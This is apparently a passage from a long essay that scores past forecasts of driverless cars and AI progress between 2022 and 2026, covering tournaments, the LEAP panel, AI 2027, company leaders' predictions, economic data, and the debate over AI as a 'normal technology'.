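| November 2017 | General Motors | Large driverless taxi service in cities in 2019 | Began charging for rides in San Francisco in 2022 and gave up in 2024 |

The basic capability arrived on time. In October 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The area had wide streets, good weather and detailed maps.

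Adoption has been much slower. In late 2026 people can pay for a driverless taxi in parts of several American and Chinese cities. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week at the start of the year and hoped to reach a million by the end. Even a million rides a week, at a generous ten miles each, would total 520 million miles a year, less than 0.02 per cent of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership, a universality forecast, was the furthest from coming true.

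The companies had extrapolated from success on ordinary roads to every situation a driver might meet. By late 2016 Google's cars had driven about 2 million miles with people ready to take over, but a driverless taxi must also handle events that occur once in many millions of miles. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road.

Proving that the cars are safe takes even longer. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive *m* miles without a single death, where

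e^(−1.2 × 10⁻⁸ × *m*) = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 250 million miles.

Google's 2 million miles were less than a hundredth of that. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to compare their rates. Over 127 million driverless miles to September 2025, Waymo's cars had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

Some experts instead underestimated what computers would be able to do. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers would struggle with, arguing that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules a driver follows. Six years later Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional human help.

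## AI forecasts of 2022 to 2026 against the results

Since 2022, forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities more often than they have overestimated them, most of all in mathematics. Most correctly expected little effect on jobs or economic growth by now, but nearly all expected AI companies to earn much less than they do.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in tournaments about world politics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and not by much. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level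 AI by 2030, so these results favour his own view, though he also marks several of his own forecasts as too slow. The original forecasts broadly support his ranking, except that by 2026 superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did.

### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Thirty-eight of the questions now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results.

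| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
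| Average | 24.6 per cent | 9.7 per cent |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the specialists have a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering "50 per cent" every time.

Across the questions in the specialists' own fields, their accuracy was nearly identical to the superforecasters'. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, and the specialists were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists also expected more of AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts more accurate.

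Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

An older set of forecasts erred in a similar way. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They showed no clear bias on economic indicators.

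### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked more precise questions since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. For most quantities, panelists give lower, middle and upper estimates, which show how unsure they are.

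One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75 per cent of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 per cent. Murphy and colleagues considered the test saturated at 90 per cent, a score that only 23 per cent of the experts expected AI to reach by 2030. According to Todd, AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026. He had forecast 32 per cent for the end of that year. For the same date, he forecast a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. This was well above the average forecast in every group, but AI had already scored 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

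The panel also forecast AI's "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. The 80 per cent time horizon is the length of software task, in a human expert's working time, that an AI completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd writes that most people expected 3 hours and that AI had reached this in April. That is right for the public's forecast, but the result was still slightly below the expert and superforecaster medians.

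In the same survey, superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did. They expected an 80 per cent time horizon of eight hours in 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives this century, was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. The panel defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as the experts had. Todd's ranking therefore fits the forecasts of 2022 to 2025 better than those of 2026.

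### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and people had solved one by then. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

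In August 2026, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers, but made progress on a related question. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Anthropic reported that Claude raised the share of these points known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

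In September an OpenAI model solved another Millennium problem by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Quanta Magazine explains that the prize version of the problem allows only smooth, well-behaved forces on the fluid, so nobody could get the result by pushing the fluid in a contrived way.

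On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI had already helped to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had not expected to see even a weaker version of the hypothesis proved in his lifetime.

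The researchers' median date was therefore about 28 years too late. Under Mullins's 30 per cent rule, the forecast would have counted as correct only if success had come between about 2045 and 2063. But a median leaves some chance of success much earlier. If the chance were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4 per cent chance of success by September 2026.

The LEAP panel did better, partly because its question was easier. In August and September 2025, 277 experts gave the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025)). The median was 60 per cent, with a quarter of the experts above 81 per cent and another quarter below 30. As a yes-or-no forecast, 60 per cent for something that happened is respectable. The timing was still a surprise, because a 60 per cent chance spread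 evenly over 15 years is only

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6 per cent a year,

and the event came in the first year. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance by December 2027.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has a median of December 2035, much earlier than the researchers' survey, but only 17 people had contributed to it. To count, the AI must also work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, so the results of 2026 may not settle the question. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee such rapid progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

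### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Some forecasters were close to the mark. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives the main results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

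| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60 per cent | 72.6 per cent |
| FrontierMath | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
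| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

The forecasters were generally accurate about abilities, though they predicted progress that was too fast on one test and too slow on two. Their largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure would still have given only about $19 billion.

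Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no better than the others at predicting the following year. They did slightly worse, though chance could explain the difference.

### AI 2027

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes a fictional leading company whose AI takes over its programming and then its research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The first big step is a "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) defines as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The scenario puts this step in March 2027, so it is too early to score its central claims.

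AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the earlier steps of the group's own scenario. For each measure, it compares the actual rate of progress with the predicted rate, so 50 per cent means that AI advanced half as fast as predicted. It puts the overall pace at about 65 per cent. Counting each prediction separately instead of averaging by category gives 75 or 84 per cent, depending on the type of average, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

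The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of the clear misses. It had AI's score rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI was taking in about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion, and by September 2026 Anthropic was taking in around $65 billion a year, against a predicted $38 billion.

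In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It conceded that the section for mid-2026 was mostly wrong. That section predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, which does not seem to have happened, and that the leading company would have better security than OpenAI or Anthropic has. The project's biggest error was about how prominent AI would be among the public's concerns.

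Everything the scenario predicts for 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is also the hardest measure to check. For programming alone, the update cites a METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. It also cites a survey in which Anthropic's own staff put the speed-up at about four times. *AI 2027* looks nearly on schedule by the staff's estimate and far behind by the study's.

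The scenario was meant as the most likely single path, but not all of its authors expected events to move that fast. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030. The authors moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone went from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

### Amodei on AI-written code

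On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that AI would make them more productive as long as this remained true.

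In a photo caption, Fortune (2025) omitted Amodei's "may" and reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year. It also presented the forecast as a threat to thousands of jobs. Amodei did expect AI to take over the remaining tasks eventually, but he gave no date.

The six months ended in September 2025. The forecast was roughly right if "the code" meant code at Anthropic. Amodei said in October 2025 that AI was writing 90 per cent of the code in much of the company and at some of its customers. The forecast was wrong if it meant software in general, since even Google reported in early 2026 that AI wrote only about half of its code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, with people still directing the work.

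This fits Todd's rule of thumb that whatever company leaders expect in six months tends to take between six and 18 months. The dates for the leaders' boldest forecasts have not yet arrived. At the same event, Amodei said that AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do anything a person can do on a computer, would arrive in two to four years, between 2027 and 2029. He put his confidence at 70 or 80 per cent. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that progress had gone about as he expected, plus or minus a year or two. That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times as long as the entire period covered by the forecast about code.

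### Work, jobs, productivity and profits

AI is now common at work, though many people use it only occasionally. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees told Gallup that they used it at least a few times a year, and 16 per cent said they used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, November 2026).

The LEAP panel forecast the share of working hours in which Americans use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Todd reports that most forecasters expected 4 per cent by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7. This looks like another forecast that was too slow, but the panel had a faulty starting point. The survey told them that the share was 2 per cent in November 2024, and a revised estimate later raised this to 4.1, as Murphy and colleagues explain. The forecasters had therefore expected AI use to double,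 whereas measured from the revised figure it grew by about 40 per cent. For 2030 the median expert predicted 18 per cent. Getting there from 5.7 in five years takes growth of

(18 ÷ 5.7)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 26 per cent a year,

which is slower than the recent rate, so this forecast is still on course.

AI's effects on the whole economy are hard to find. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. In figures that Fortune published in December, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had risen by 2.1 per cent in a year, about the average since the 1940s. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported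 any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

These figures support most forecasters, including Todd, who wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. There is no sign of unemployment on that scale so far, but he allowed one to five years, so the figures do not yet refute his warning. AI's abilities have advanced faster than their economic effects, as they did in radiology and driverless taxis.

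Revenue is the exception. Superforecasters in LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and according to Todd the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high. Revenue can grow this fast with little effect on the economy, since $100 billion is only about 0.3 per cent of American output and some of the customers are abroad.

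### A sceptic's forecasts

Some people predicted that the AI boom would collapse. Dan Luu, who had found well-known futurists nearly always wrong, also checked the predictions of Ed Zitron, the AI sceptic he saw cited most often (Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*). In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that it, Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow.

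| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | First half of 2026, against a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | up 30 per cent |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | up 23 per cent |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | up 18 per cent |

Profits rose at all three as well. Luu concedes that Meta could in theory be dying slowly, but he also objects to Zitron's reasoning, which relied on an outside company's estimate that Facebook was losing users. Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline in users, and its income was climbing. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* describes the rest of Luu's review as one wrong prediction after another.

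The claim that these companies had run out of ways to grow was wrong. Their growth is weak evidence about whether their spending on AI will pay off, though, because Meta and Google still earn most of their money from advertising. Zitron's record is a poor guide to sceptics in general, because those who doubted that AI would soon change the economy have been much more accurate than those who predicted that the industry would fail.

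### Why the forecasts ran slow

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and they probably apply to other forecasters too. The first is that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, leading models went from gaining about 8 points a year to about 15. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, which would mean a gain of about 23 points over two years. Progress stayed on the faster trend, which gives about 30.

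Expecting a return to the older trend was reasonable. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* found that electronic components tend to improve in bursts. When a component's performance jumped, an average of 79 per cent of the three-year gain came in the first year. Someone who knew that history would have expected AI to slow down after 2024.

The other reason is that benchmark scores are easy to misread. If a score doubles from 5 to 10 per cent in six months, someone who assumes it will keep gaining 5 points every six months expects 20 per cent after a further year. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 40 per cent. Progress that is steady on a logarithmic scale therefore looks slow at first and then sudden.

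A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100 per cent, so it is better to work with the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. FrontierMath makes a good test. The best score was 2 per cent in late 2024 and 40.7 per cent a year later, which means that the odds rose from 0.020 to 0.69, or about 34 times. For the next nine months, the two ways of reading the trend give

40.7 + 0.75 × 38.7 ≈ 70 per cent in a straight line,

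0.69 × 34^0.75 ≈ 9.6, or 91 per cent, by the odds.

The actual score was 94 per cent. The second method did very well, but its success depends on the starting point. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24 per cent, and a forecaster starting from that score would have predicted about 55 per cent with either method. Reading the scale correctly would have helped, but much of the progress in 2026 was faster than even a careful extrapolation suggested.

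### A short and selected record

Most of these forecasts cover less than four years, and their errors are not independent. The Olympiad medal, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all involve mathematics, and the same few models produced the results, so they should not count as three separate surprises.

Mathematics and programming may also be unusual, because a computer can check the answers. After the Riemann proof, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) raised the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Forecasters asked about benchmarks because they had the best data on them, so the record is weighted towards the areas where AI improved fastest.

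Other collections of forecasts show different results. *2025 in AI predictions* gathers public statements about that year and found that most overestimated AI, though people tend to notice and save the boldest claims. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 (48 per cent) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong, but its forecasts don't include probabilities.

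Forecasters have also been too confident in both directions. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer. When the question was how AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right (Carlini (2025)).

Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of settled forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses, along with benchmarks that often saturate within two years of their release. Forecasters cannot use a saturated benchmark to tell whether progress is continuing, so they have to start again with a new one. A good short-term record also does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least accurate forecasters held much the same views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The tournament's next large group of questions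 comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, which specialists gave a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent.

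## What past failures do and do not imply about AI

People who doubt that AI will transform society often cite the forecasts of atomic cars and household reactors. Written out in full, their argument has three premises:

- Confident universality forecasts have usually failed.
- Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, are confident universality forecasts.
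- A new forecast deserves about as much confidence as similar forecasts have earned.

If all of this is true, forecasts of transformative AI deserve little confidence. Each premise is partly true, but how strong the argument is depends mainly on which past forecasts count as similar to those about AI.

### Remembered failures

None of the studies that scored old lists of predictions separated forecasts that a technology would become universal from the rest, so the claim that such forecasts usually fail relies on remembered cases. People remember failures better than successes. They rarely collect old forecasts that most offices would have computers, because those forecasts now sound obvious.

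An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 40 of 100 universality forecasts came true, and people remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They will remember 30 failures and 4 successes, a success rate of

4 ÷ 34 ≈ 12 per cent

instead of 40.

Defenders of AI forecasts also select their examples. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews points to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Spending was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion, so the forecast was good, though too low. But Matthews chose it to answer the sceptics, and it concerned spending on AI rather than the effects of AI.

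### How confident AI forecasts are

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide people who expect AI to transform society, whom they call "transformationalists", into strong and weak. The strong ones consider the transformation inevitable. In 1983 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted a "singularity", a point where technological progress runs away from human understanding. He was more certain that it would come than how it would come, and said the technical route was "not important". The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist. He thinks superintelligence is likely if current trends continue and it is technically feasible, but he doesn't guarantee either condition.

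Past failures are a good reason to reject Vinge's certainty. They count for much less against Bostrom, who has already allowed for being wrong.

Most AI researchers are less confident still, since their answers move by decades when the question changes slightly. In the 2023 survey that gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, as Sarma and colleagues report. They explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording.

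### Recalibrating a 90 per cent forecast

Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance that AI will do most office work by 2036. On Muehlhauser's reading, Kahn and Wiener were about that sure of the hundred innovations they forecast, and about 45 per cent of those came true. Someone who knew nothing else about the new forecast should therefore lower it to about 45 per cent. That is a large cut, but the record gives no reason to lower the forecast to zero.

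Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing and communication were more accurate, with about 80 per cent correct. If those are the reference class (the past cases to which a new case is compared), the new forecast falls only from 90 per cent to 80. The 80 per cent figure is less secure because it comes from fewer forecasts. If Albright's nine fields were about equal in size, each had about 11 forecasts, and nine successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate from 48 to 98 per cent.

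Both calculations use the same method, so their results differ only because of the choice of class. Other classes would give an even wider range of answers. Luu's grading of Kurzweil would cut the forecast to 7 per cent, while the Army's forecasts about information technology would leave it at 87 per cent, although neither set of predictions came with a stated confidence of 90 per cent.

A forecast about office work belongs partly to computing and partly to the study of how employers behave, so it makes sense to split it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will be able to do the work by 2036 and, if it can, a 45 per cent chance that employers will have handed most of it over by then. The whole forecast then has a chance of

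0.80 × 0.45 = 36 per cent.

The 45 per cent is only a placeholder, since Kahn and Wiener's list was mostly about inventions. But the split shows where an optimist about computing and a sceptic about the economy disagree.

Confident sceptics also need to correct their forecasts. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI will not do most office work by 2036 should ask how often similar denials have proved right. The physicists who called atomic power hopeless in 1936 were proved wrong within a generation, and AI researchers expected a Millennium problem to remain unsolved until about 2054.

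### AI as a normal technology

The best-known sceptical case draws on technologies that succeeded, rather than on failures such as atomic cars. In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to succeed too, but over decades. A comparison with atomic cars would instead suggest that AI may never do what people expect.

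Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, making useful products with them, and adopting those products. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. Language models are the method, and a code editor that uses them is a product. Early adopters then make simple apps for themselves, and people later adapt to highly personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy.

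Their evidence on safety comes partly from a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as judging the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to spot. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected.

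Learning from experience is also slower outside a computer. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and better data, but the process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty wherever mistakes have serious consequences or employees have never written down the necessary knowledge.

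They also distrust headline adoption figures. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A later estimate put the share at 5.7 per cent at the end of 2025, which is still small, though it grew faster than "decades" might suggest.

In September 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They did not claim the disappointment as support for it, and they did not think a new breakthrough should count against it. Their argument does not need AI to stop improving, they wrote, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them.

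This makes the thesis hard to test against AI's abilities, though it can still be tested against economic data. The original essay also predicted two limits on those abilities: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It predicted that AI would outperform people by as much as it does in chess in only a few real-world mental tasks. Mathematical research now looks like one of those few. It is a bigger exception than chess, but it fits the theory in one respect, because a proof needs no road test or clinical trial.

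They were too dismissive of ChatGPT's growth. They attributed its first 100 million users largely to curiosity and noted that it had only 200 million a year later. The slowdown did not last, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Their case about depth of use was stronger. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day.

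oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a gradual impact would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is sound. A slow start is compatible with a technology that eventually does things no earlier one could, and electrification is evidence only about the pace.

### Fast progress, little disruption

In 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania separated two predictions that people in the AI industry make: that AI will improve very fast and that it will transform the world. He thinks they were clearly right about the first, and that this makes the absence of faster growth and large job losses "even more puzzling".

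Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026 was also more accurate about technology than about its social effects. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls the essay "frighteningly accurate". Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the technology, but say that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he has conceded this.

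The journalist Derek Thompson made a similar case in May 2026, when American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Even that growth may overstate AI's effect so far, because building data centres adds to growth whether or not the AI they run makes anyone else more productive.

In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, offers an explanation for Hanania's puzzle. He expects a change as big as the industrial revolution but slower than Silicon Valley predicts. AI could invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of trials and approvals. This "weak link" limits speed more than output. If AI doubled the share of drugs that passed their trials, twice as many would reach patients, even if each trial took as long as before.

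The evidence on jobs is less clear than either side suggests. Garicano says official statistics show no fall in translation work, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists translators among the few occupations with substantial losses.

Hanania's puzzle is strong evidence against forecasts that AI would transform the economy by now. It is little evidence against forecasts for the 2040s, because electricity had not visibly changed the economy four years after Edison opened his New York power station either. Even people who expect AI to be important mostly expect modest growth at first. *How to give a commencement speech about AI without getting booed*, from Faster, Please!, describes a survey of more than 500 people in which economists and AI professionals both gave about a 47 per cent chance to "moderate progress", where AI automates substantial work but falls well short of surpassing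 people generally. The economists expected near-term growth of about 2.5 per cent a year in that case.

### Effort and method

Karnofsky thinks today's AI forecasts should do better than those of the science-fiction writers he had scored, who mostly guessed off the cuff. The AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and on reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours. The forecasters state probabilities, and most have practised calibration. He thinks even someone who can't tell whether these forecasts are as good as Asimov's or as poor as Heinlein's should take them seriously. But he was partly judging his own organisation's work.

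Luu objects to the method of "longtermists", people such as Karnofsky who give great weight to the distant future. He says they share the futurists' bad habits of rounding figures up to fit the theory and assuming that growth will itself make growth faster.

Kurzweil's forecast for computer chips went wrong, despite his data and plenty of effort, because he looked at the shape of a curve without asking what produced it. He plotted the progress of silicon chips and added one much older point from before silicon. That point bent the fitted curve upwards, and he concluded that the rate of exponential growth would itself keep rising. Chip engineers already expected the period of fast progress to end and smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed. According to Luu, undergraduates were learning this in class at the time.

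Luu's objection is a good reason to distrust any AI forecast that only extrapolates a rising trend. It has less force against forecasters who understand how the technology works, and Luu himself says that good forecasters all have deep knowledge of their field.

The idea that progress will speed itself up also has a better basis in AI than in most fields. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, whereas reactors never helped to design lighter shields. If AI also took over the research, each advance could speed up the next. Sarma and colleagues describe three views of what would follow: steady acceleration that outsiders can watch, a jump inside a laboratory before anyone outside notices, or continued slow progress because hardware, data or new ideas run short.

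The effect depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. Research as a whole then goes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6 times as fast.

Even instant coding would only double the pace. To get more, AI would have to choose better experiments or need fewer of them.

People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the finding about misjudgement is now more useful than the one about speed.

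Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because obstacles outside the AI system would remain. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. The history of atomic technology offers no evidence on this question, because no atomic machine could improve itself.

### Disagreements about history

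Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that the dispute over transformative AI is less technical than it looks. They reduce it to three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or slow down.

The question about intelligence is philosophical, and it matters less for forecasting than they suggest. A machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would change mathematics whether or not it was intelligent. The other two questions are historical, and forecasters on both sides have answered them badly. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated the growth of coal output into a general law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century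 later Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth always levels off in an S-curve, fitted one to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans are now online.

Data from the early part of a curve cannot settle such arguments. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is

*r* × (1 − *x* ÷ *K*),

where *r* is the rate at the start, *x* the present level and *K* the ceiling. At 5 per cent of the ceiling, growth that began at 30 per cent a year has slowed only to 28.5, which is too small a change to see in most records.

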